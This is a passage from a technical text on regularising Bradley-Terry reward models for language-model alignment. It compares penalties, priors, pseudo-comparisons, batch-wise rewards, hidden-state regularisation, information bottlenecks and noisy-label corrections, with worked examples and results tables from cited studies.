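Lorenz and Worliczek give a counterexample with a single unknown number x. The loss is 1 - 4x³ + 3x⁴, which is lowest at x = 1, and the size is |x + 1|, which is smallest at x = -1. If the size may be at most 1, x must lie between -2 and 0. The loss falls throughout that range, so the constrained solution is x = 0. The slope of the loss is -12x²(1 - x), which is zero at x = 0. For any positive lambda, a small enough step to the left therefore raises the loss by less than it lowers the penalty. No penalty of this form gives x = 0, although the constraint and the noise budget both do.

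In Kaltenbacher and Klassen's version, loss is the ordinary squared error, size is the absolute value, and the flat spot comes from a cubic relation between the unknown and the prediction. This is closer to a neural network, where the loss is convex in the margins but the margins are a complicated function of the weights.

Ramirez and colleagues give an example in which the penalised solution jumps from one end of the range to the other as the penalty weight c changes. The task is to minimise cos(x) for x between 0 and pi/2, with sin(x) at most 0.5. The solution is x = pi/6. The penalised objective cos(x) + c × sin(x) is arch-shaped, so its minimum is always at one end of the range. If c is below 1, the minimum is at pi/2, where sin(x) is twice the limit. If c is above 1, it is at 0, where sin(x) is 0 and cos(x) is at its largest.

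The same kind of jump can happen with a reward network. Suppose the margin is the product of three weights, one from each of three layers, and the penalty is lambda/2 times the sum of their squares. The smallest penalty for a margin D is lambda × 1.5 × D^(2/3), reached when the weights are equal. This penalty rises steeply at first and then flattens, so it is not convex in D. With ten wins in ten, the best margin falls to 1.13 as lambda rises to about 2.54, and then jumps to zero. The predicted preference therefore can't fall between 50% and 76% for any lambda, though a bound on the squared weights could produce any value in that range.

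Whether the penalty, the constraint and the noise budget are equivalent depends on what the penalty acts on. They are equivalent if only the last layer is trainable, because the loss and the usual penalties are then convex in its weights. They also lead to the same training margins if the penalty acts on those margins and the network is flexible enough to produce any set of them. Equivalence is not guaranteed if the penalty acts on the weights of the whole network. Gradient training also may not find the best solution, whichever form is used, so for a large reward model the equivalence is at most a rough guide.

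A developer who needs a particular limit may therefore not be able to reach it by trying values of lambda. Ramirez and colleagues describe a network that had to have at least half of its parameters at zero. A search over penalties took seven training runs to come within one percentage point of that target. They recommend learning the multiplier, lambda, during training. After each training step, the program raises lambda if the constraint is violated and lowers it, though never below zero, if the constraint is met with room to spare.

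They tested this on a classifier whose average predicted probability for one class had to be at least 70%. None of 20 fixed penalties met the target to within a percentage point, while the adaptive method did so with 15 of 20 step sizes from the same grid. They acknowledge that a finer grid of penalties might well have included a suitable one. The adaptive method's multiplier can also oscillate, and on the cosine example the method converged only with extra damping.

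Ramirez and colleagues limit their argument to non-negotiable requirements, and say that a penalty may suit a regulariser or a soft preference better. Reward shrinkage is usually one of these softer cases, because nobody knows exactly how large a margin should be. A constraint makes more sense when its bound comes from outside the fit, such as a known limit on how one-sided preferences can be, or a separate limit for each pair based on how strong the labeller's preference was.

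### A penalty as a prior

A squared penalty is equivalent to a prior belief that margins are normally distributed around zero. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a margin given the labels is proportional to the likelihood times the prior. Taking the negative logarithm turns the likelihood into the loss and a normal prior with variance v into D²/(2v), plus a constant. The penalised estimate is therefore the most probable margin given the labels, under a prior with variance 1/lambda.

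A developer can judge lambda by how one-sided the prior implies preferences will be. With lambda at 1, the prior on the margin has a standard deviation of 1, and only about 3% of pairs are more one-sided than nine to one. With lambda at 0.1, the standard deviation is 3.16, and nearly half of all pairs are more one-sided than that. Someone who knows the data can probably say which is more plausible. If the penalty applies to each response's reward separately, as in Varin and Firth's model, the margin is the difference between two independent rewards, so its variance is 2/lambda.

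The exact shape of the prior seems to matter less than its width. Varin and Firth also simulated strengths from distributions with much heavier tails than the normal, and their ridge method predicted results almost as well.

### A penalty as invented comparisons

Adding invented comparisons also keeps a margin finite. One invented win for each side changes a record of ten wins to none into eleven to one. The maximum likelihood estimate of the margin is then log 11, or 2.40, which gives the stronger response a 91.7% probability of being preferred.

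The number of invented wins also corresponds to a prior. *Prior Distributions for the Bradley-Terry Model of Paired Comparisons* (Whelan, 2017) lists a prior for two items that treats every win probability as equally likely. On the log-odds scale, its density is proportional to s(D)(1 - s(D)), the likelihood of one win each way. Half a win each way similarly corresponds to the Jeffreys prior, a standard choice when little is known in advance.

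The number of invented wins is easier to choose than lambda. Glickman (2026), in *Regularization in Paired Comparison Models via Pseudo-Games and Phantom Players*, suggests asking how much one would trust a single win. If A has beaten B once and nothing else is known, adding delta invented wins each way gives a predicted probability q = (1 + delta)/(1 + 2 × delta) that A beats B again. Solving for delta gives delta = (1 - q)/(2q - 1). A developer who thinks one label justifies a prediction of 75% would add half a win each way, and one who thinks it justifies only two-thirds would add a whole win each way. In a reward model's loss, this means giving each pair's actual label a weight of 1 + delta and the reversed label a weight of delta.

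Invented comparisons behave like a squared penalty when the margin D is small. Delta invented wins each way then add about delta × D²/4 to the loss, plus a constant, so one win each way matches a lambda of 0.5 in the halved convention. For large margins, the added loss grows only in proportion to the margin, so invented comparisons shrink a large, well-supported margin less than a squared penalty does. With ten wins in ten real comparisons, one invented win each way gives a margin of 2.40, while a lambda of 0.5 gives 2.13. With a hundred wins in a hundred, the margins are 4.62 and 3.91.

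Glickman considers two ways to arrange the invented results when there are many items. The first uses pseudo-games, which add delta wins each way between every pair of items. They put disconnected groups on a common scale but leave the overall level of the strengths undetermined. The second adds a phantom player whose strength is fixed at zero and gives every item an equal weight of wins and losses against it, which also fixes the level. A phantom response with a reward of zero for every prompt would do the same for a reward model, but only by convention, so scores for different prompts would still not be comparable.

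Glickman compared both methods with an ordinary ridge penalty on all 2,430 games of the 2025 Major League Baseball regular season, choosing each setting by cross-validation. The Milwaukee Brewers were the strongest team in every fit and the Colorado Rockies the weakest.

| Fit | Chosen setting | Equivalent weight on squared strengths | Milwaukee minus Colorado | Predicted chance that Milwaukee wins |
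|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | none | 0 | 1.365 | 79.7% |
| Ridge | 0.01 | 12.2 | 0.820 | 69.4% |
| Pseudo-games | 1.26 wins each way per pair | 9.4 | 0.907 | 71.2% |
| Phantom player | 40 wins and 40 losses per team | 10.0 | 0.887 | 70.8% |

The third column converts the settings to one scale, on which the penalty has no factor of 1/2. The ridge software averages the loss over games and halves the penalty, so its setting of 0.01 becomes 0.01 × 2,430/2. For the other two methods, the column uses Glickman's approximations for small strengths, which are delta × 30/4 for 30 teams and a quarter of the phantom player's weight. The fits with larger weights shrink the gap more, so the remaining differences probably come more from how strongly each method shrinks the estimates than from the shape of its penalty.

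The agreement with ridge is close, but baseball is an easy test. The teams are so evenly matched that cross-validation favoured the equivalent of 80 invented games per team, against 162 real ones. All the regularised strengths are below 0.65 in absolute value, where the two penalties have almost the same shape. The margins in Pukdee and colleagues' reward models averaged around 10. Between a margin of 0 and 10, a quadratic penalty that matches one invented win each way near zero would rise by 25, while the penalty from the invented wins would rise by only 8.6. The maximum likelihood estimates for baseball are also finite, so the example does not cover the one-sided data that make regularisation necessary for reward models.

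The choice between pseudo-games and a phantom player can matter when earlier results determine which pairs people compare next. Hamilton and Tawn (2024), in *Parameter estimation methods in Comparative Judgement*, simulated assessments of 100 items with 20 comparisons each. When they paired items at random, both methods greatly reduced the bias in the estimated strengths. When they paired items with similar records, as in a Swiss chess tournament, only pseudo-games, out of four penalties, reduced the bias effectively. Developers who pick close pairs for labelling because they carry the most information may face the same problem.

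### Firth's method and the ranking lasso

Maximum likelihood tends to overestimate the size of margins. David Firth proposed a correction in 1993 that removes the largest part of this bias in large samples. For logistic regression, it adds half the logarithm of the determinant of the information matrix to the log-likelihood. The information matrix is the sum of z zᵀ × s(D)(1 - s(D)) over pairs, where z is the pair's feature difference. Its determinant shrinks towards zero as margins become extreme. *Jeffreys-prior penalty, finiteness and shrinkage in binomial-response generalized linear models* (Kosmidis and Firth, 2018) proves that the corrected estimates are always finite if the features are linearly independent across the data.

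Firth's method also amounts to adding artificial comparisons to the data. As Hamilton and Tawn explain, for each comparison it adds half of that comparison's leverage to each side's wins. Leverage measures how much a fitted prediction depends on its own data, and the leverages of all the comparisons sum to the number of free parameters. With two responses there is one free parameter, so the method adds half a win to each response in total. If one response wins all ten comparisons, its estimated margin is then log 21, or 3.04.

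Kosmidis and Firth illustrate the benefit of Firth's method with data from early in the 2014–15 basketball season, when the Philadelphia 76ers had lost all 17 of their games. Standard software estimated their strength relative to the San Antonio Spurs as -19.24 with a standard error of 845, and gave no warning. A routine significance test on those numbers would show no evidence that the teams differed, although the Spurs had won 13 of their 17 games. Firth's method gives a finite estimate and a usable standard error.

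The Jeffreys-prior penalty has no strength setting to tune, which is convenient but limits how much it can shrink the weights. In Varin and Firth's study of 28 Premier League football seasons, it gave better predictions of later matches than maximum likelihood in every season, but a tuned ridge penalty usually did better still. The Jeffreys-prior penalty is also undefined when there are more features than pairs. With 4,096 features and 1,000 pairs, for example, the determinant of the Fisher information matrix is zero for every set of weights.

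The ranking lasso penalises the absolute differences between strengths instead of their squares. *The Ranking Lasso and Its Application to Sport Tournaments* (Masarotto and Varin, 2012) states it first as an Ivanov constraint on the weighted sum of those differences and then as the equivalent penalty. An absolute penalty can shrink a margin to exactly zero, whereas a squared penalty only makes it smaller. If one item wins all ten comparisons with another, a penalty of lambda × |D| gives a margin D of log 9, or 2.20, when lambda is 1, and zero when lambda is 5 or more.

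The following table shows the preference that each of these penalties predicts after one win and after ten.

| Addition to the summed loss | One win in one | Ten wins in ten |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Squared penalty, lambda = 0.1 | 84% | 97% |
| Firth's method (half a win each way) | 75% | 95% |
| One win and one loss for each response against a phantom | 74% | 94% |
| One invented win each way | 67% | 92% |
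| Squared penalty, lambda = 1 | 60% | 84% |
| Absolute penalty, lambda = 1 | 50% | 90% |

Most pairs in a preference dataset have a single label, so the differences in the middle column matter more. A single label has no effect under the absolute penalty, but with ten labels this penalty shrinks the margin less than the squared penalty does with the same lambda.

Treating small differences as zero sorts items into groups. In Masarotto and Varin's analysis of the 2010–11 National Football League season, one version of the method divided the 32 teams into seven groups, the largest with 18 teams. They report better predictions than with maximum likelihood. In *Ranking and Selection from Pairwise Comparisons*, Gu and Koenker (2021) found a similar penalty disappointing at recovering the true order of 100 simulated players, though they suspect they chose lambda poorly. When they applied it to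 citations among 86 journals, it ranked the top ten in the same order as maximum likelihood did.

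## Penalising the rewards and the network that produces them

The penalties described so far act on a single margin or on a fixed list of items. A reward network can score any response, so a developer can also penalise the rewards it gives to the training pairs or restrict the network itself.

### Three penalties on the rewards

Training proceeds in batches, which are groups of pairs that the network scores before each update of its weights. For a batch of B pairs, where r1 and r2 are the two rewards in a pair, a developer can multiply any of these penalties by a weight lambda and add it to the average loss:

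- batch-wise sum-to-zero regularisation (BSR): the square of the average of all 2B rewards
- centring: the average over pairs of (r1 + r2)²
- squared rewards: the average over pairs of r1² + r2²

Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025) proposed BSR in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, and Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) used centring in *Helping or Herding?*. The table gives the value of each penalty for some batches of two pairs.

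| Rewards in the two pairs | Margins | BSR | Centring | Squared rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (6, 4) and (6, 4) | 2 and 2 | 25 | 100 | 52 |
| (6, 4) and (-4, -6) | 2 and 2 | 0 | 100 | 52 |
| (1, -1) and (1, -1) | 2 and 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| (5, -5) and (5, -5) | 10 and 10 | 0 | 0 | 50 |

BSR is zero whenever the whole batch averages zero, and centring is zero whenever the two rewards in each pair are opposite. Neither changes when the margins grow from 2 to 10. The squared-reward penalty does, for a reason that a little algebra makes clear:

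r1² + r2² = (r1 + r2)²/2 + (r1 - r2)²/2

The first term is half the centring penalty and the second is half the squared margin. Of the three penalties, only the one on squared rewards directly shrinks margins.

If the network can shift the level of each pair freely, it will set r1 + r2 to zero, and the squared-reward penalty reduces to lambda × D²/2. This is the ridge penalty from the ten-wins example, except that a training program normally adds it every time a pair appears in a batch. Ten labels on the same pair therefore add ten penalties, so the shrinkage does not fade as evidence accumulates. With lambda at 0.1, the predicted preference is 84% after either one label or ten unanimous labels, whereas applying the penalty once to the pair would give 97% after ten. If 80% of people prefer a response, even unlimited labels give a prediction of only 71%. A developer who wants the penalty to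 act like a prior has to divide it by the number of labels on the pair.

Centring can also shrink margins when the same response appears in several pairs. Suppose labellers compare every pair among three responses with rewards a, b and c. The sums a + b, b + c and a + c are all zero only if all three rewards are zero. In general, when labellers compare every pair among K responses, the squared pair sums add up to (K - 2) times the sum of the squared rewards, plus the square of the total reward. Centring is therefore partly a squared-reward penalty when a developer splits rankings into pairs, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT.

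### Why developers centre rewards

The free constant in each prompt's rewards does not affect the best policy for a single reward model, but it can matter when several models are combined into an ensemble, as Eisenstein and colleagues wanted to do, for instance by taking the median or the lowest of their scores. Suppose one model gives response A a reward of 2 and response B a reward of 1, while another gives them 5 and 7. The first model gives the lower score to both responses, so an ensemble that takes the lowest score rates A higher by 1, and the second model has no effect. After centring, the scores for A and B are 0.5 and -0.5 from the first model and -1 and 1 from the second. The ensemble then gives A a score of -1 and B a score of -0.5, so B ranks higher.

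Eisenstein and colleagues give the penalty a small positive weight. Their printed formula adds the penalty to a log-likelihood that they maximise, which would favour large sums. The plus sign would be correct if they were minimising a loss.

Centring puts different models on a common scale for the same prompt but not across prompts, since the rewards for two excellent answers to one question will average about zero, and so will the rewards for two terrible answers to another. There is also little evidence that centring makes a single reward model more accurate. *BaseReward* (2025), which describes a reward model for text and images, tested the penalty at weights from 0 to 0.1, along with a correction for response length, and its default training setup uses neither.

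### The puzzle of BSR

BSR should have even less effect than centring. In the classical Bradley-Terry model, a penalty on the overall mean only fixes the origin of the scale. It introduces no bias, because subtracting the mean from every strength brings the penalty to zero without changing any margin. Yet Hong and colleagues report that BSR makes reward models more accurate on unfamiliar data and narrows the spread of a quantity inside the network.

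That quantity is the length, or norm, of the hidden state phi(x, y), the list of numbers that the last layer turns into a reward. Hong and colleagues start by writing the reward as a product of three factors:

r = (norm of w) × (norm of phi) × (cosine of the angle between them)

They then ask which factor grows during training. The weights w start at random values with a norm of about 1. The gradient for w is (1 - s(D)) times the difference between the two hidden states. Early in training this difference is small, because the hidden states of a language model tend to lie close together, and later 1 - s(D) is small. The norm of w should therefore change little, and it stayed near 1 in all the models they trained with the plain loss.

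The margin is also a product of three factors, with the difference between the two hidden states in place of phi. Since the norm of w barely changes, the loss can fall only if this difference gets longer or points more nearly along w. Hong and colleagues found that the average length of the difference grew steadily during training, as did the spread of lengths, with a tail of very large values. Earlier research on image classifiers had linked growing outputs of this kind to overconfidence. By analogy, Hong and colleagues argue that an excessive spread in the norms of hidden states is the main source of over-optimisation, by which they mean that the reward model keeps improving on familiar data but not on new prompts and responses.

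The argument is weak where it links this diagnosis to BSR. Hong and colleagues give the gradient of the penalty with respect to a hidden state as r × w/B, where r is that response's reward. This would push hardest on the most extreme rewards, but it is the gradient of a different penalty, the average squared reward. The gradient of BSR is m × w/B, where m is the average reward in the batch. Every response therefore gets the same push, and if the batch averages zero there is no push, even on a response with a reward of 50.

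BSR does have a second effect, which comes from using random batches. The average of a batch varies by chance, and it varies more if the pair sums differ widely. Over random batches of B pairs, the expected penalty is

(overall mean reward)² + (variance of r1 + r2)/(4B)

With one pair per batch, BSR is a quarter of the centring penalty. As batches grow, it approaches a penalty on only the overall mean reward. Hong and colleagues used batches of 128 pairs and a lambda of 0.001 in their main experiment. With these settings, if the pair sums had a standard deviation of 10, their variance would add only 0.0002 to the loss, while an overall mean reward of 10 would add 0.1. The variance term would be larger if the program averaged each processor's share of the batch separately, but it would still penalise pair sums and not margins.

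A more likely explanation is that keeping the rewards near zero can reduce the norms and the differences between them without shrinking any margin. Suppose w has a norm of 1, so that the reward is the component of the hidden state along w, and suppose the rest of the hidden state has a norm of 10. Rewards of 20 and 18 then correspond to hidden states with norms of 22.4 and 20.6. Rewards of 1 and -1 have the same margin, but both norms are 10.05. It is hard to tell whether this is what happened. If it is, centring should work at least as well, but Hong and colleagues did not compare BSR with centring or with squared rewards.

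### How well BSR predicts preferences

Hong and colleagues built their test from UltraFeedback, in which 17 language models supply four responses to each prompt. An existing reward model called ArmoRM provided all the labels in place of people. The training set had 51,200 prompts with one pair each. The four validation sets differed in whether the prompts, and the models that wrote the responses, had appeared in training:

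- familiar prompts and familiar response models, using the two responses to each training prompt that the training set left out
- new prompts and familiar response models
- familiar prompts and four new response models (Gemma 2 2B, OLMo 2 7B, SmolLM2 1.7B and Mistral 7B)
- new prompts and new response models

The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on ordinary conversations, then trained a reward model from each with four random seeds. The next table gives the detailed results for the four smaller models. The first validation set has two responses per prompt, so it is scored by accuracy. The others have four responses per prompt and are scored by Kendall's tau, the share of pairs that the model orders correctly minus the share that it orders wrongly. A tau of 0.6 means that the model orders 80% of pairs correctly.

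| Starting model | Loss | Both familiar (accuracy) | New prompts (tau) | New response models (tau) | Both new (tau) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | plain | 81.3% | 0.616 | 0.512 | 0.507 |
| | BSR | 81.3% | 0.620 | 0.525 | 0.521 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | plain | 84.2% | 0.684 | 0.560 | 0.557 |
| | BSR | 84.2% | 0.685 | 0.562 | 0.557 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | plain | 84.8% | 0.679 | 0.620 | 0.609 |
| | BSR | 84.9% | 0.702 | 0.640 | 0.631 |
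| Qwen2.5 3B | plain | 85.0% | 0.705 | 0.592 | 0.587 |
| | BSR | 85.4% | 0.720 | 0.599 | 0.611 |

BSR almost always helps, and it helps more on unfamiliar data, but the gains are small. The largest gain on the hardest set is 0.024, or about 1.2 more correctly ordered pairs per 100. Qwen2.5 1.5B gains almost nothing. Hong and colleagues report that the advantage grows with model size within each family. Testing on responses from new models lowers scores by far more than BSR raises them. With the plain loss, Qwen2.5 3B scores 0.705 on new prompts but 0.587 when the response models are also new. Hong and colleagues conclude that preference datasets should include responses from many different models.

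They also tried three other losses, partly to test their diagnosis. A hinge loss, which stops increasing a margin once it reaches a fixed size, did better than the plain loss on the hardest set for two of the four models and worse for the other two. Another loss, which divided the margin by the square root of r1² + r2², did worst on that set. The divided margin cannot exceed 1.414, and it reaches that limit whenever the chosen reward is positive and the rejected one is its exact negative. Rewards of 0.1 and -0.1 therefore give the same loss as rewards of 5 and -5, so the loss does not control how far apart the rewards are.

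The third alternative added terms that push every chosen reward above zero and every rejected one below it. Hong and colleagues expected it to inflate the hidden states further and do worse than the plain loss, which it did in every case. That fits their account, but the extra terms may also do harm by applying the same zero point to every prompt, so that a good response that lost to a better one has to score below a bad response that beat a worse one.

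In a larger experiment, Hong and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on 80,000 preference pairs compiled by Skywork, an AI company, and tested it on the RM-Bench benchmark. In the benchmark's hard pairs, the two responses differ only subtly.

| Weight on BSR | Hard pairs | Normal pairs | Easy pairs | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47.8% | 74.0% | 88.4% | 70.1% |
| 0.0001 | 47.9% | 74.3% | 87.4% | 69.9% |
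| 0.001 | 52.1% | 73.5% | 85.0% | 70.2% |
| 0.01 | 55.7% | 72.5% | 81.9% | 70.0% |

BSR raised accuracy on hard pairs and lowered it on easy ones, so the overall score hardly changed. This may still be an improvement, since Hong and colleagues cite a finding by RM-Bench's developers that accuracy on hard pairs best predicts how well a policy will do, while accuracy on easy pairs predicts almost nothing. The row without BSR is a model that Skywork released, not a rerun of the same training without the penalty. However, the run with the smallest penalty weight nearly matches it, and the trend across the other rows does not depend on the Skywork model.

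The researchers also measured the effective rank of the hidden states, which is roughly the number of independent directions they use. For the plain model it was 23.3 on the training data and 33.8 on RM-Bench, and for the BSR model it was about 33.5 on both. The researchers interpret the plain model's increase as a sign of overfitting. However, the two models have almost the same rank on RM-Bench, so they differ in how they represent the training data.

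### Weight decay, dropout and early stopping

Older methods of restricting a network, such as weight decay, do not refer to rewards. Weight decay multiplies every weight by a number slightly below one at each training step. For a linear model trained to convergence by ordinary gradient descent, this is equivalent to a ridge penalty. A large reward model is fine-tuned only briefly and at a very low learning rate, so weight decay shrinks its weights very little. In the widely used AdamW algorithm, each step shrinks the weights by a fraction equal to the learning rate times a decay coefficient. Hong and colleagues trained their 3-billion-parameter models at a learning rate of at most 3 × 10^-6, and one pass over their data takes 400 steps. A decay coefficient of 0.1 would shrink the weights by at most 0.012% over that pass.

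Stronger weight decay could erase some of what a pretrained network has learned about language, because it pulls the weights towards zero. Penalising the weights' distance from their starting values makes more sense here.

Dropout sets a random fraction p of the features to zero at each training step and multiplies the rest by 1/(1 - p), so that the average stays the same. To see what this does in the linear case, suppose the program draws a separate random selection for each of the two responses. The noise in the margin then has variance

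p/(1 - p) × sum over features j of w_j² × (phi_j(chosen)² + phi_j(rejected)²)

If the noise is small, dropout raises the expected loss by about half this variance times s(D)(1 - s(D)), so it acts like a ridge penalty that is stronger for features with large values. It also discourages weight on features that are the same in both responses, such as the topic of the prompt, because these features cancel out of the margin but their noise does not. Because s(D)(1 - s(D)) is tiny at large margins, dropout with little noise does little to limit margins that are already large.

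Early stopping is simpler and probably matters more in practice. It limits reward margins that would otherwise keep growing, and affects which patterns the network learns. Features that predict many labels develop early because many pairs reinforce them, whereas the network usually has to train on a mislabelled pair repeatedly to memorise it.

Many developers stop after one epoch (one pass through the data). Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), whose method *InfoRM* is described below, did so explicitly to prevent overfitting. During the first pass, the network scores each pair before learning from its label, so the loss on each new batch also estimates how well the network predicts unseen labels. This stops being true if responses recur within the epoch. InstructGPT's reward model overfitted in a single pass when OpenAI shuffled all the pairs from each ranking into one dataset. OpenAI solved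 the problem by putting all the pairs from a prompt into the same batch.

### Keeping the features of the language model

A new reward head starts with random weights, and its early gradients can distort the features that the language model learned in pretraining. Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024) try to prevent this in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*. Their generalizable reward model (GRM) keeps the original output layer, which predicts the next word, alongside the reward head. Both layers use the same hidden states, and the network trains on a combined loss:

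(1 - alpha) × (-log s(D)) + alpha × (text-generation loss)

The hidden states then have to remain useful for generating text while they learn to predict preferences. Yang and colleagues tried three text-generation losses. One was the DPO loss, and another was the DPO loss without the starting model's probabilities. The simplest, which they call SFT regularisation after supervised fine-tuning, uses only the chosen response:

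-log s(b × log pi(chosen))

where b is a constant and pi is the probability under the text-generation layer. Long responses have very low probabilities, for which this loss is close to -b × log pi(chosen), the ordinary loss for training a language model to produce the response.

Yang and colleagues motivate these losses with a worst-case problem. They fit the reward to the labels while minimising the highest KL-penalised reward that any policy could obtain from it, which discourages the reward model from overrating responses outside the data. Substituting the formula for the best policy turns this objective, under some assumptions, into the reward loss plus a DPO term and an SFT term. In the derivation, the reward determines the policy exactly, but in GRM the two have separate output layers and share only the hidden states, so the derivation does not fully justify the method.

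In the main comparison, they trained reward models from Gemma 2B on 400,000 or 40,000 pairs from the Unified-Feedback collection. They tested accuracy on held-out pairs from the same collection and on two outside datasets, HHH-Alignment (helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness) and human judgements from MT-Bench.

| Method | Training pairs | Unified-Feedback | HHH-Alignment | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
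| Reward head only, other weights fixed | 400,000 | 63.8% | 66.4% | 69.5% |
| Plain loss | 400,000 | 72.1% | 73.4% | 71.2% |
| Ensemble of three | 400,000 | 72.8% | 76.8% | 73.7% |
| GRM with SFT loss | 400,000 | 73.2% | 79.8% | 73.4% |
| Reward head only, other weights fixed | 40,000 | 63.9% | 68.6% | 68.2% |
| Plain loss | 40,000 | 68.8% | 70.3% | 69.1% |
| Ensemble of three | 40,000 | 69.9% | 72.2% | 71.1% |
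| GRM with SFT loss | 40,000 | 71.5% | 78.7% | 73.0% |

GRM trained on 40,000 pairs beat the plain loss trained on 400,000 on both outside datasets, so on these tests adding the extra loss helped more than using ten times as much data. Freezing the pretrained features completely gave the worst results, which shows that the network needs to adapt its features and that the restriction can easily be too strong.

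The results on RewardBench, a benchmark covering chat, safety and reasoning, are less consistent. With Mistral 7B, GRM raised the average score from 68.2% to 78.4% on 40,000 pairs, but only from 76.3% to 77.6% on 400,000. With Gemma 2B and 400,000 pairs, GRM scored 70.8%, about the same as an ensemble (71.0%) and label smoothing (70.6%), which penalises overconfident predictions. One variant, with a linear reward head and the DPO loss without a starting model, scored below the plain loss when trained on only 40,000 pairs. In a larger test, Yang and colleagues trained all the weights of Llama 3 8B for one epoch. GRM scored 87.0%, against 84.7% for an existing reward model with the same starting model and training data. Most of the evidence supports GRM, especially when preference data are scarce.

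### An information bottleneck

InfoRM restricts how much the reward head can know about a response. Miao and colleagues make the network compress each response into a short list of between 32 and 128 numbers, called the latent representation. For each number, the network outputs a mean and a variance, and the program draws a random value from the corresponding normal distribution. A small second network computes the reward from these values. The loss for a pair is

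-log s(D) + lambda × [KL(chosen) + KL(rejected)]

where each KL term measures how far the distribution of the latent numbers is from a standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and variance 1. (Miao and colleagues write beta for this weight, but it has nothing to do with the KL penalty on the policy.) For one latent number with mean m and variance v, the KL term is (m² + v - log v - 1)/2. A number that ignores the response can keep a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, which costs nothing. If its mean is 1 for good responses and -1 for bad ones, it costs 0.5 for each response. The network cannot avoid this cost by using tiny means and amplifying them later, because random noise with a variance of 1 would drown them out, and reducing the variance to 0.01 would cost 1.8.

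The rationale is that a reward model should discard information irrelevant to preference. Miao and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data and compared it with a standard reward model. Accuracy on the same kind of data barely changed, from 73.6% to 73.7% on helpfulness and from 72.3% to 72.7% on harmlessness. On outside data, it rose from 65.4% to 66.6% on AlpacaEval and from 40.6% to 46.9% on multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA. As with BSR and GRM, the benefit appears mainly on unfamiliar data, although most of it here comes from TruthfulQA.

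Miao and colleagues also noticed that over-optimised responses from a policy tend to be outliers in the latent representation, but not reliably in the hidden states of a standard reward model. The follow-up paper, *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025), keeps the bottleneck and measures how far each response lies from the starting model's responses, relative to the usual spread of those responses. Responses that exploit the reward model lie much further out than normal ones.

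A bottleneck can leave spurious features in place, because its KL terms penalise all information about a response and the network keeps whatever improves its predictions of the labels enough to outweigh the penalty. If labellers tend to choose longer responses, length helps to predict their choices, so the network may keep it even if length is not what makes those responses better. The preference labels alone are not enough to separate the reason for a choice from a pattern that happens to accompany it.

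*reWordBench* (2025) adds a penalty when a reward model scores a response and its paraphrase differently, using paraphrases written by Llama 3 70B. Nobody has to label the paraphrases, because a faithful paraphrase should be about as good as the original. The model trained this way lost less accuracy than a standard one when the researchers altered the test inputs, including in ways quite unlike paraphrasing.

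## Correcting for a known rate of wrong labels

Shrinkage makes a reward model less confident about every comparison, whether or not its label is right. A developer who knows roughly how often labels are wrong can put the errors into the model instead. The simplest assumption is uniform flipping, in which chance reverses each label with the same probability epsilon, the flip rate. If a share s(D) of people prefer response A to response B, the share of labels that favour A is

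(1 - epsilon) × s(D) + epsilon × (1 - s(D)) = epsilon + (1 - 2 × epsilon) × s(D)

If 87.5% of people prefer response A to response B and the flip rate is 10%, 80% of the labels favour A. The majority stays the same for any flip rate below 50%, so with unlimited labels a flexible model would still rank the two responses correctly. But flipped labels make the margin look smaller than it is, and at a 10% flip rate no preference can appear stronger than 90%.

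Uniform flips also make the preferences inconsistent with the Bradley-Terry model. Suppose people prefer A to B and B to C by four to one, and A to C by sixteen to one, as the model requires. After 10% of the labels flip, the odds are 2.8, 2.8 and 5.8 to one. Under the model, the first two imply odds of 8.1 to one for A over C, so no set of rewards fits all three.

### Three remedies

Write L(D) for the plain loss, -log s(D). Label smoothing counts each label as 1 - epsilon of a win for the chosen response and epsilon of a win for the rejected one:

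(1 - epsilon) × L(D) + epsilon × L(-D)

Eric Mitchell proposed this for DPO in 2023, under the name conservative DPO.

A second approach puts the error into the likelihood, so that the loss becomes the negative logarithm of the probability of the label after flipping:

-log[(1 - epsilon) × s(D) + epsilon × s(-D)]

Christiano and colleagues corrected for wrong labels in 2017 by assuming a 10% chance that the labeller answers at random. Half of the random answers match the labeller's preference anyway, so the assumed rate of wrong labels is 5%.

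The third remedy comes from Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, who subtract the loss for the opposite label:

[(1 - epsilon) × L(D) - epsilon × L(-D)] / (1 - 2 × epsilon)

This loss is unbiased, meaning that its average over the random flips equals the plain loss on the clean label. A clean label with loss L(D) stays the same with probability 1 - epsilon and flips with probability epsilon. In the average, the terms in L(-D) cancel, and the coefficient of L(D) is [(1 - epsilon)² - epsilon²]/(1 - 2 × epsilon), which equals 1.

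Suppose that A wins eight of ten comparisons with B, so the plain estimate of the margin is log 4, or 1.386. Smoothing at 0.05 turns eight wins and two losses into 7.7 and 2.3, which lowers the estimate to 1.21. Putting a 10% flip rate into the likelihood raises it to log 7, or 1.95, because a true preference of 87.5% would produce 80% of labels in favour of A. The unbiased loss with the same flip rate is equivalent to having 8.75 wins and 1.25 losses, which also gives an estimate of log 7.

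Smoothing therefore moves the estimate in the wrong direction if the flips are real, because the labels already contain one round of flips and smoothing in effect applies another. At a rate of 10%, a true preference of 87.5% appears as 80% in the labels and as 74% after smoothing. Smoothing may still be useful as shrinkage.

Ray Chowdhury and colleagues derive smoothing as an upper bound on the error likelihood's loss, but the example shows that minimising the bound can give a quite different answer from minimising the loss itself. They also call both losses biased because neither averages to the plain loss on clean labels. Despite this bias, the error likelihood still gives a correct estimate of the margin when the flip rate is right and there are enough labels.

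### Unanimous labels

The remedies differ even more when A wins all ten comparisons.

| Method | Eight wins in ten | Ten wins in ten |
|---|---|---|
| Plain loss | 1.39 | infinite |
| Smoothing at 0.05 | 1.21 | 2.94 |
| Smoothing at 0.1 | 1.05 | 2.20 |
| Error likelihood, flip rate 5% | 1.61 | infinite |
| Error likelihood, flip rate 10% | 1.95 | infinite |
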